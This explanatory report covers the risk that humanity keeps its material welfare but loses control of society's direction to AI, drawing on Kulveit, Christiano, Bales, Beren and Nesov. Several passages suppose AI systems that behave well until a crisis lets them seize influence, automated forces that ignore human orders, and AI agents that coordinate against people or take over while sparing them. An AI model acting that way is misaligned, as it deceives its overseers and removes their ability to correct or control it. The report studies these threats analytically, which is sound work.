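# Loss of human control over society's direction while AI sustains human welfare

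## What the outcome is and how it differs from extinction or collapse

Much of the debate about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns human extinction. A smaller literature deals with a future in which people survive and live well, at least materially, but no longer have a say in society's direction. Writers in this field call this loss "disempowerment". Humans as a group lose effective influence, meaning the practical ability to set collective goals, challenge decisions and reverse arrangements through institutions. They can lose it while keeping formal authority, such as the right to vote or to sign a law.

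A hypothetical country a few decades from now holds elections on schedule, with respectable turnout. Parliament sits and ministers sign bills. Crime has fallen, the hospitals are excellent, and every household receives a payment that rises each year. AI systems write the bills, tell ministers what existing law means, run the agencies and detect most protests before they form. One year the voters elect a party that promised to move land and electricity from data centres to housing. The new ministers find that nobody on their staff understands the systems well enough to change them without breaking services that everyone relies on. Their advisers, also AI systems, recommend changing nothing, and the ministers agree. A different party wins the next election and also changes nothing.

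Several of these details come from published accounts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a state that keeps its democratic procedures while politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. The officials who cannot change the systems beneath them appear in *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep their votes and offices after actual power has moved elsewhere.

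### Three conditions

This outcome requires three conditions: human welfare is secure, people have lost effective influence over society's direction, and they have no realistic way to regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth in absolute terms while their share of influence falls. The imagined country is in this condition. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, even in an economy that looks rich. This could happen if household payments bought less each year because AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. The two conditions are hard to separate cleanly. Kulveit and colleagues compare absolutely disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter but have no means of securing them if the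 farmer changes his mind. The citizens of the imagined country may also lack the means to secure their welfare. "Secure" welfare here means that provision is reliable in fact, whether or not people could enforce it.

Now suppose that welfare continues and the new ministers succeed. They order the electricity system to change its priorities, and it does. When it performs badly, they replace it with a competitor's system. This country has automated nearly everything without disempowering anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People do not need to supervise every action or understand every component, but they do need to be able to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines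 control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control exists at several levels. For example, a city may still be able to choose to have fewer cars even if its engineers cannot explain the timing of its traffic lights. Control also belongs to particular people, so a ruling party can have it while the citizens do not.

If a parliament hands its powers to an AI administration for a ten-year emergency and then takes them back, its citizens lose a great deal during those years, but Sienicki and Sienicki do not count a finite interruption as permanent disempowerment. They ask for separate evidence that control cannot be restored. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave one reason why people might be unable to regain it. Once they have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers,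 they have no other workforce to turn to, and the system is much more powerful than they are. He said that almost all of the "people" doing anything would not want the change undone.

Society's loss of control is different from harm to individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines "situational disempowerment" in current chatbot use, where a person may, for example, act on a badly distorted picture of reality. That can happen to many users in a society that still governs itself.

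### Extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) distinguish three extreme outcomes. In human extinction, no humans remain alive. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic means of restoring it, which can happen even while people are healthy and prosperous.

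Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment can overlap, but each needs its own argument. Human populations live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a claim of extinction needs an explanation of why nobody adapts and survives. A claim of irreversible collapse needs an explanation of why the survivors never rebuild, and a claim of permanent disempowerment needs an explanation of why people who have wealth, schools and parliaments could not regain their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the route to disempowerment as a chain in which consequential authority passes to AI, human agency erodes, the means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. For example, a count of the jobs or decisions AI has taken over is some evidence that authority is passing to AI, but little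 evidence that the loss will be permanent.

These futures cannot be ranked by death toll either, because a catastrophe could kill billions and leave the survivors able to recover, while a large and healthy population could remain powerless permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore describe a civilisation using three measures together: biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. In the imagined country, survival and capacity are high, but agency is close to zero.

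They also give some probability notation, which exposes a gap in a common way of reasoning about risk. Let E be any of the three endpoints and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

An analyst who starts from catastrophes and asks how likely people are to recover from them estimates only the term with C. This in effect sets the other term, which covers slow disempowerment without a catastrophe, at zero. How much influence people have now, which Sienicki and Sienicki write as a value between 0 and 1, is also distinct from the probability that people avoid losing it permanently. A country under a short emergency regime might score low on present influence but have good prospects, while the reverse might be true of a democracy that is steadily dismantling its means of correction. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for either quantity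 and treat the scale as shorthand. Whether permanent disempowerment is also an existential catastrophe, one that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, depends partly on a judgement about which kinds of influence matter.

### Power over people and power to act

"Losing power" can mean several things, and Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates them using two notions from political theory. One person has *power over* another to the extent that they can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the ability to take a broad range of actions. Having power over someone does not necessarily disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach sets the training and assigns positions with the team's consent and for the players' good.

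He then distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means living under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation means losing the power to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friendships and some meaning. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. The imagined country suffers disenfranchisement without incapacitation. It may also suffer domination. On a view associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, AI systems dominate people if they could control them illegitimately, even if they never do.

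Given these distinctions, humans will not necessarily lose power just because AI systems gain it. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to gather power is that money, resources and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to gain power to act, which one party can gain without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich while her patients also become more capable. For humans to lose power, something further would have to happen, such as AI systems taking resources that people need, directing people illegitimately, or shaping the world without consulting them.

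How much damage follows depends on the systems' goals. A system with a narrow task, such as advising on one stock trade within the next minute, has little reason to run civilisation, but one with "broadly-scoped" goals, which extend over long periods and large scales, might have a reason. Systems that seek power over people to use their labour or remove them as a threat must be strong enough to subdue people, yet weak enough that human labour is still useful to them or human resistance still dangerous. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and allows that it may not exist. Trade might also serve the systems better than force. He concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and he regards the existing case for expecting these as speculative.

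That conclusion covers AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power. Bales mentions but sets aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or shape. His doubts about power-seeking machines with vast goals don't make that possibility less likely, because it doesn't require such machines.

One of Bales's cases comes close to the prosperous outcome. Humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs its own affairs, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. They might leave Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people hold weapons that deter conquest. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. It is also a borderline case under the three conditions, because people would still steer their own society but would have no say in almost everything else.

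### Four routes

People could end up with secure welfare but no influence over their society's direction in at least four ways. For each, the table shows who or what would make the decisions and why that decision-maker would keep providing for people.

| Route | Who ends up deciding | Why people are still provided for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement | No single ruler: AI systems inside firms, agencies and media, under competitive pressure | The economy grows, and ownership of capital, redistribution or a basic income passes part of the gain to people |
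| AI takeover that spares people | The AI systems that seized power | The systems care slightly about people, or attacking them costs more than it gains |
| Seizure by a small group using AI | The members of the group | Provision is cheap for them, and they choose it out of concern or to keep order |
| Deliberate handover to an AI guardian | The guardian | People gave it the task of looking after them |

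Human welfare is least certain in the scenario where an AI takes over but spares people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* weighs an AI's motive to keep humans alive against the resources needed to do so, and expects industrial expansion to kill everyone if the motive is absent. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, but still put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover at about 50%.

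Bales's definition of disenfranchisement would exclude rule by a small group, because it requires that no human, not even a single dictator, shapes events. This report includes the case because humanity as a group has lost its influence if everyone outside the ruling group has permanently lost theirs. The welfare of everyone outside the group then depends on what the rulers want.

80,000 Hours treats the guardian separately from the unintended routes. It grants that a society of happy people under benevolent AI management could look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose to cede the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. It worries about an unintentional handover that few people would endorse. However, consent does not change the classification. All three conditions hold if people cannot dismiss the guardian, even if choosing it was wise. If they can dismiss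 it, they have only delegated control.

### Where the argument comes from

Christiano's blog post *What failure looks like* (March 2019) is an early statement of the gradual route. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Trial and error can show which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between how well society can pursue the two kinds of goal, so that society would increasingly pursue measurable stand-ins for what people care about. The stand-ins would then stop matching what people care about. Police forces would lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulated them into thinking their money had changed something. People would fix the measures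 for a while, until the fixes also became too complicated for humans to reason about.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In his scenario, people do get richer for a time, and informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until a crisis lets them stop. It also allows for a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

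In the comments, Christiano argued that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people even as humanity lost the ability to steer, though this phase might be short in calendar time. Carl Shulman replied that the middle ground was unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that does roughly what they want, would use it to improve the rest and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. If Shulman is right, a prosperous but powerless society is more likely to be temporary, though losing control of the future does not by itself determine how well people would live afterwards.

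Christiano described what happens if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend. Six years later, Kulveit and colleagues dropped that premise. They argue that humans could lose control of society's direction even if every AI system followed its instructions, because the problem lies in economies, states and cultures. Their argument has six steps.

1. These social systems are at present "fairly aligned": they broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees it.
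2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of hold weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use economic power to shape policy and the policy brings them more economic power.
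6. If the systems drift together, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to sustain themselves.

The most distinctive claim is that social systems have served people partly because they depended on them. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money mainly because somebody needs the customer's work. Even a totalitarian state depends on people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders. On this view, good laws and good intentions explain less of why these systems have served people than they appear to.

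Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has seen a society without this dependence, so its effect is hard to recognise and nobody has directly tested their prediction that the systems would drift once it ended. The final step, from lost influence to lost subsistence, is doubtful for a separate reason: governments might keep redistributing enough for everyone to live well, in which case disempowerment would stay relative. Kulveit and colleagues would still regard that as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fell below today's, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards goals they chose.

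## How people could be provided for when their work is no longer needed

Whether people can still meet their needs after losing control over society's direction depends on what they live on once employers stop needing them. Most now live on wages, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product in the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Without wages, people would need some other claim on what the economy produces. They could own capital, receive transfers from a state, or depend on AI systems that place some value on human lives. Those relying on capital or transfers would also need someone to enforce their legal claims.

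### Human work in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards AI labour. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing. Employers owe their staff minimum wages, safe workplaces and social security contributions, but have almost no such obligations for software. People who expect AI to take over a skill may also stop learning it early, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

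They write that workers' share of US GDP has stayed "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century". Current official data do not support this. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The BLS series covers nonfarm businesses and the 60% refers to the whole economy, which could explain some of the gap in level but not the downward trend. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), which indexes the same series to 100 in 2017, shows the labour share falling from 95.3 in the third quarter of 2025 to 93.7 a year later.

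Individual record lows deserve some caution because BLS revises its figures. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reported a first estimate of 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, which is lower than the 53.0% later called a record. The current index implies about 53.4% for the second quarter.

The decline also began long before current AI. Daily Sabah attributes it to weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad and, more recently, to automation and potentially AI. Observers disagree about the past two years. UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), relaying Fortune's reporting, cites the economist Raymond Robertson, who thinks automation is displacing some workers. It also cites Mark Regets of the National Foundation for American Policy, who links slow labour force growth to immigration policy. By his organisation's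 count, the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025.

US employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, and either explanation could account for the slowdown. If firms were replacing staff on a large scale, layoffs would probably be rising, but they were little changed at 1.6 million in September 2026, while vacancies rose to 7.5 million. Productivity growth hasn't clearly risen above its recent average either. The Tribune reports an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, when output rose but hours worked barely did, but growth over the full year was 2.1%, about the average since late 2019. Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that a 15% productivity gain from AI could displace 6–7% of jobs, while AI also creates new ones. That would be a serious disruption, but the economy would still need most people's work.

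When the labour share of income falls, the money goes to business owners and shareholders. The 2026 figures therefore measure a shift in income from workers to owners, not from people to AI.

### Income from capital

If AI takes over most work, firms will still pay dividends, interest and rent to whoever owns them and their equipment. The law gives owners a claim to this income, so this source of support doesn't depend on anyone's generosity.

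Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why income from capital could far exceed wages. Until now, capital and labour have complemented each other. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and the people who use them earn more. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. Robots that can operate, repair and build other robots would end the shortage of labour. Owners could then keep adding machines without reducing what each one earns, and their share of income would rise towards 100%.

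In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way but doubts that it will reach 100%. Albrecht argues that investors build more machines only while the return exceeds the reward they want for waiting plus the value the machines lose each year. Fast progress makes AI a better substitute for workers, but it also makes last year's hardware obsolete. If investors want 3% for waiting and machines lose 30% of their value a year, the return must exceed 33%. For capital's share to reach 100%, the return on one more machine would have to stay above that level forever, however many machines already existed. Otherwise accumulation would stop at some point, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income and workers taking the rest.

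People would then keep some bargaining power as workers, so the dispute matters for their influence as well as their income. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, though nobody has observed such an economy. One of their examples uses 100%, which is far above Albrecht's threshold. Both sides agree that firms have so far found it hard to replace workers with machines, and Albrecht says he doesn't know how easy it will become.

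If nearly all income goes to capital, it reaches only people who own capital. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and 42% own no shares. The poorer half of the population keeps about half its wealth in property, mostly family homes. A modest house near Kansas City, for example, does not help produce computers or robots. Small investors also cannot buy shares in many of the fastest-growing AI companies, because these are still private. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

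Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives a milder forecast in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was before the transition. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening, because rich people save more of their income and have access to better investments. In either case, a family that starts with no capital gets no investment income, and one that spends its capital could not earn it back by working.

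### State transfers

People without capital would depend on a state that taxes those who have it. Carl Shulman argues in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin that keeping them rich would not require governments to become more generous. Governments already redistribute a noticeable part of output, and in some places their spending reaches half of GDP. If output rises a hundredfold and the percentage redistributed stays the same, the payments rise a hundredfold too. If a country produces $50,000 per person and pays a tenth of that to its citizens, for example, each receives $5,000 a year now and would receive $500,000 after the expansion.

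Private charity might even be enough. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, the gift would amount to $500,000 for every person on Earth after their wealth had doubled 16 times. That would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months.

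Shulman is optimistic only if citizens have some political influence or the people in charge are willing to keep spending a modest part of the wealth on them. In one respect, this willingness should come more easily than today because, as Trammell and Patel point out, the state would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. But a government that doesn't need its citizens' work may have less reason to listen to them.

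Taxing the wealth could also become harder. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country then has twice as much of the capital as the high-tax country after about a decade if the interest rate is 5%, and within a year if it is 100%. Robot factories that need no local workforce could go almost anywhere, and a country that attracted enough of them might outgrow any country that tried to punish it for its low taxes. Albrecht adds that investors can escape even a worldwide tax by saving less. There would then be fewer machines, which would lower wages for as long as people still work.

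Citizens of poor countries are in the weakest position. Poor countries catch up with richer ones by bringing modern equipment to underused workers, and they lose this advantage when equipment no longer needs workers. Oil and minerals would help a few of these countries, but Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at around 5%. Most people in poor countries would need transfers from foreign governments that they cannot vote out.

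### How income and influence separate

A simple formula shows how people can become richer while their economic influence shrinks. Let H be the income that people control at the start and A the income that AI systems control. Human income grows at rate g and AI income at rate k. After t years, the human share of the total is

s(t) = H·e^(gt) / (H·e^(gt) + A·e^(kt)).

Suppose that the two start equal, and that human income grows by 3% a year and AI income by 10%.

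| Years | Human income, relative to the start | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 33% |
| 25 | 2.1 | 15% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 3% |

After 50 years, people are about four and a half times as rich and nobody has taken anything from them, but AI income is about 148 times what it was. People's share of total income depends only on the starting ratio of human to AI income and the gap between the two growth rates, so even very fast growth in human income doesn't protect that share if AI income grows faster. If human income grew at 9% a year instead of 3%, people would be 90 times as rich after 50 years, but their share would still have fallen to 38%.

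People's share of total spending matters because producers make what buyers will pay for. A construction company that can build either flats or data centres will choose based on who pays more. If people control half of all spending, their wishes shape much of what the economy does, but at 3% they are a niche market. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end point at which almost all economic activity serves AI operations irrelevant to human goals, while GDP growth still looks excellent.

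A state could give people a minimum share of income by taxing AI-run firms and paying citizens a fixed percentage of the firms' output. A 20% payment would keep people's share of income at 20% or more. People could decide how to spend the money, but whoever set the percentage could also lower it. People could therefore lose influence even while their share of income held steady.

### Whether owning capital preserves influence

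The formula treats people and AI systems as separate earners. If people own the AI systems and the firms that use them, all the income goes to people and the human share need not fall. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren (2024) doubts that this would last. His main analogy is the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics but had little or no influence 100 to 200 years later. Growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories, railways and canals, and much of it went to firms that started small and reinvested their own profits. A landowner who wanted to spread his risk could not buy a share of everything, and even today no index fund covers every start-up.

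Beren also explains how wealth could pass to newcomers who start with nothing. Landlords knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set rents that took nearly all of a tenant's surplus. They did not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so factory owners paid ordinary rent and kept the rest. Similarly, an AI agent might borrow $1 million from human savers at 20%, earn 25%, and keep the $50,000 difference, which it could invest for itself. To prevent this, lenders would have to know every borrower's prospects well enough to charge for them in full, which is hardest when the economy is changing quickly.

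Small losses of ownership compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they will have half of their original share after about 69 rounds. Beren thinks that incumbents in today's economy probably capture less than half of new value. If owners lost half their share in each round, they would have less than 1% of the original after seven. These calculations assume that owners regain nothing. If AI systems also lost 1% of their share to people in each round, through taxes or bad bargains, the human share would settle at half of the total.

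The analogy is also weaker because the newcomers of the Industrial Revolution were human, so humanity as a whole lost nothing to them. Trammell and Patel reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Beren's, because in the future they describe, the entrepreneurs are AI systems that people own and pass on. New founders would no longer displace old fortunes, and the heirs of today's richest investors would end up with almost everything.

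The disagreement depends largely on whether AI systems can hold assets for themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Beren's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* notes that the law currently gives them no property rights. Kulveit and colleagues think some systems might in effect come to own themselves. Beren sees little direct economic incentive to build such independent agents, though he worries that firms will gradually grant AI systems more autonomy. Another commenter expects companies to want agents that can pursue long-term goals, because these are worth more to an employer.

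Beren's more persuasive argument applies even if AIs own no property. Suppose a retired nurse's pension fund holds small stakes in ten thousand AI-run companies. Her payments keep growing, but she doesn't know what the companies are doing. Her fund manager has little reason to study any one of them, while each company's AI managers know its business thoroughly and work much faster than any human overseer. Investors already have limited control over the firms they own, usually just enough to prevent the worst abuses, and Beren expects them to have less over AI-run firms. People might then lose any practical chance of regaining control while they still own most of the shares.

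One reply is that this problem disappears if AI managers reliably do what the owners want. A commenter on the LessWrong copy compares this to an industrial revolution in which each aristocrat's share of the capital came with an equal share of the industrialists and workers, all fully devoted to enriching that aristocrat. This is a good answer to Beren, but loyal AI managers would protect people only in proportion to the capital they own. If ownership is as unequal as Trammell and Patel expect, a small group would keep its influence while everyone else lived on transfers. They therefore favour redistributing capital itself, not only the income from it.

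Another commenter objects that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answer that this counts only the families that survived, and mention the French royals and the Qing dynasty. If the objection is correct, the heirs live comfortably but no longer govern, which is close to the future Beren predicts for humanity. He expects people's quality of life to rise well above today's as their share of the economy declines.

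### Who enforces the claims

A share or a pension is worth something only if somebody enforces the owner's claim to it. Taxpayers now fund the courts and police that do this, and most of them have something of their own to protect. AI-run firms might support the same system because they need contracts with one another. Beren's forecast assumes that peace holds, though he allows that it might not. If people kept confiscating the surplus that independent AI agents produced, the agents would have a clear incentive to coordinate against them.

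In the discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one commenter asks why very powerful AI would tolerate a property system that worked against it, when it could abolish the system or rewrite it without human rights. Another replies that armies and police forces may build powerful AI specifically to defend the present order. That would protect owners unless the AI stopped obeying or the people commanding it broke the law and took the property for themselves.

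### AI systems that value human lives

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that people might live well even if superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could ignore human law. He compares this situation to how people treat animals. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people extract something useful from them, and wild species die out when preserving them takes substantial resources or is difficult to coordinate. Nesov argues that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to exploit them. It would also be too strong for people to threaten, and would need very little of its resources to keep them alive and comfortable.

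When people's work is no longer needed, a slight regard for humanity would be enough for AI systems to provide for them. Nesov compares this to how people would probably treat an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They would not want the octopuses to die out or suffer if saving them were safe and took very few resources. Training on human writing might leave AI systems with about this much concern for people, and the concern would last if the systems could also prevent their own values from drifting. People would then live as well as their allotted resources allowed, while AI kept nearly everything else.

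Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does. An AI that left Earth alone would therefore give up roughly one part in 2 billion of those resources.

One commenter on Nesov's essay argues that an AI might not provide for people even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. In an analogy the commenter borrows from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the sunlight that Earth needs is worth as much to the AI as a couple of dollars are to a billionaire, and billionaires don't hand you a couple of dollars. Another commenter answers that people do spend something on endangered species and historical relics, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would preserve humanity. The first commenter agrees, but adds that people would not get to choose how they were preserved.

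Nesov concedes that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, which is a serious problem for the prosperous version of the future. This would preserve what he calls the future of humanity, but it would not help the people who died. An AI that cared a little about humans might choose this course if it wanted to use Earth's materials quickly. The early period is also dangerous because people could still threaten AI systems that don't yet have an overwhelming advantage, so leaving people alone would be riskier and take more resources than it would later.

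The argument also assumes that how much AI systems care about people falls within a fairly narrow range. A commenter calls this a fragile equilibrium, because slightly less concern would lead to extinction and slightly more would lead to real power-sharing. Nesov acknowledges that minimal concern is a necessary premise and gives reasons to think it plausible, but nobody can yet test it on a superintelligence.

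### Competition for land and energy

All the comfortable futures described above assume that people can keep buying what they need. That could stop if AI-run firms outbid people for scarce resources. Kulveit and colleagues add that suppliers could also stop making goods for people once people were a tiny part of the market. Entertainment could be almost free in such an economy while some necessities became unaffordable.

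The example with 3% and 10% growth shows how this could happen to people whose incomes are rising. An income that grows to four and a half times its original size buys four and a half times as many manufactured goods if factories can make more of them at the same price, but nobody can make more land in the same way. If people and AI-run firms spend the same proportion of their income on a fixed area of land, each side's share of the land matches its share of total income. People's share would fall from half to about 3%, and relative disempowerment would become absolute for anyone who could no longer afford somewhere to live.

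People who already own land could refuse to sell, so tenants would suffer first. Land and energy may also stay affordable for a long time. Natural resources now receive 5% of world income, a share that has been flat or falling, and Trammell and Patel expect it to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Shulman calculates that capturing 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply about a million watts per person, compared with the thousands of watts each person uses today. Beren thinks it may be easier for AI systems to expand into space than to price people out of key resources on Earth, but he expects large-scale construction in space to take centuries. Competition for resources would be most dangerous if AI-run industry filled the Earth long before it could expand into space.

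## How governments could stop depending on their citizens

Once nobody paid for their work, people who own no capital would need the state to support them, but the state would no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues think a government's need for its citizens may do more than elections to make it serve them.

### What citizens can withhold

A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also needs most of them to pay willingly, because it could not force everyone. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because rulers needed money and soldiers from the population.

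A tax on wages cannot support a state if hardly anyone earns wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, for example, the maximum falls from about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income to 18% when it receives 80% and 5% when it receives 95%. Governments would then have to tax AI companies or consumption. Citizens would still pay a sales tax, but this would give them little leverage if the money came from the state.

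Governments also need people to carry out their orders. A minister who wants to deport a minority needs clerks to compile the lists, drivers to run the buses and officers to make the arrests. Some of these workers may resign, leak the plan or work slowly. AI systems in the same jobs would not resist in these ways unless somebody had designed them to.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that police and soldiers restrain a government in two ways. If a government badly mistreats its forces, or the communities they come from, those forces may stage a coup or fail to defend the government against one. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints while making the government stronger.

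Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. A housing officer may accept a late form because the applicant was in hospital, even if the rules make no exception. An automated office might treat people more consistently and take fewer bribes, but it would make such exceptions only if its operators allowed them. If AI systems also wrote and interpreted laws, those laws could become so complex that citizens would need AI to challenge a decision.

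Citizens' last resort against a government is to strike or revolt. A rail strike works because it stops the trains, so it would achieve little if AI ran them. Mass protest can still threaten a government that doesn't need the protesters' work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect advanced surveillance to let a state predict unrest and stop it before it builds up.

Governments have ordinary reasons to automate these jobs. AI staff could be cheaper and work around the clock, and a country that kept human soldiers and planners might fall behind its rivals. Rulers may also like officials who do not build independent power bases or object on moral grounds. The public could benefit from lower crime and better services, so voters might support each step.

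It is less certain how much of their freedom people owe to being needed. The Soviet Union depended on its workers and soldiers but gave them almost no say in government. A state that needs its people has a reason to keep them alive and productive, but it may do this by force. Even so, Soviet guards and soldiers could refuse orders, and some did in 1991.

### AI in government, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. Its AI system is meant to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government expected the system to cut the time it takes to make laws by up to 70%. The cabinet and the rulers of the emirates still decide what becomes law.

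In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online portal, as a "minister" that would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them of corruption. The legal change was smaller, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini models to draft regulations. Department staff heard at a demonstration that AI could do most of the writing. Human officials would still review the drafts, and the White House would still examine important rules before the department issued them.

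Officials have therefore kept the final decision in all three countries, at least formally. The number of people a government needs to reach that decision changes first. A department that once needed dozens of engineers and lawyers to write a safety rule might need only a few to check one, which leaves fewer people inside the government who can object. The Emirati case also shows that AI can strengthen rulers without taking power from voters, since citizens there already had little say over federal law.

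### When the state provides the welfare

Kulveit and colleagues worry that state transfers would solve people's economic problem but weaken them politically. Suppose a teacher now pays $15,000 a year in tax and receives public services worth $12,000. The state needs her money and her teaching. Twenty years later, AI does the teaching, and she pays no tax and receives $60,000 a year from the state. She is much better off, but she can no longer put pressure on the state by withholding her taxes or work, and it can threaten to cut off her entire income.

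Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Markets used to serve the teacher because she earned and spent money. Now the government has to make sure the economy serves her, so the outcome depends on whether the government still does what citizens want. The government has also gained economic leverage over citizens, while competition with other states and its reduced need for people are pushing it away from their interests.

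The same problem affects other attempts to use one part of society to correct another. A state that protects citizens from manipulative AI-made media gains power over what they see and hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the state to prevent abuse also gives power over the state to whatever manipulates them.

Some payments make citizens more dependent on the government than others. A government can more easily punish a citizen if it must persuade parliament to renew her income each year than if it owes her that income under a constitution with independent courts. But courts need somebody to carry out their judgments. If the executive controls an automated police force, a constitutional right to an income is secure only while the executive is willing to obey judges.

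### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already receive much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Those funded by oil are the closest thing to a test of the argument. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways in which oil could keep a government unaccountable. People who pay little tax may demand less representation, and patronage can quiet those who still demand it. A rich state can also crowd out independent groups or spend more on its security forces. Growth based on oil may not produce the educated and specialised workforce that tends to bargain with rulers.

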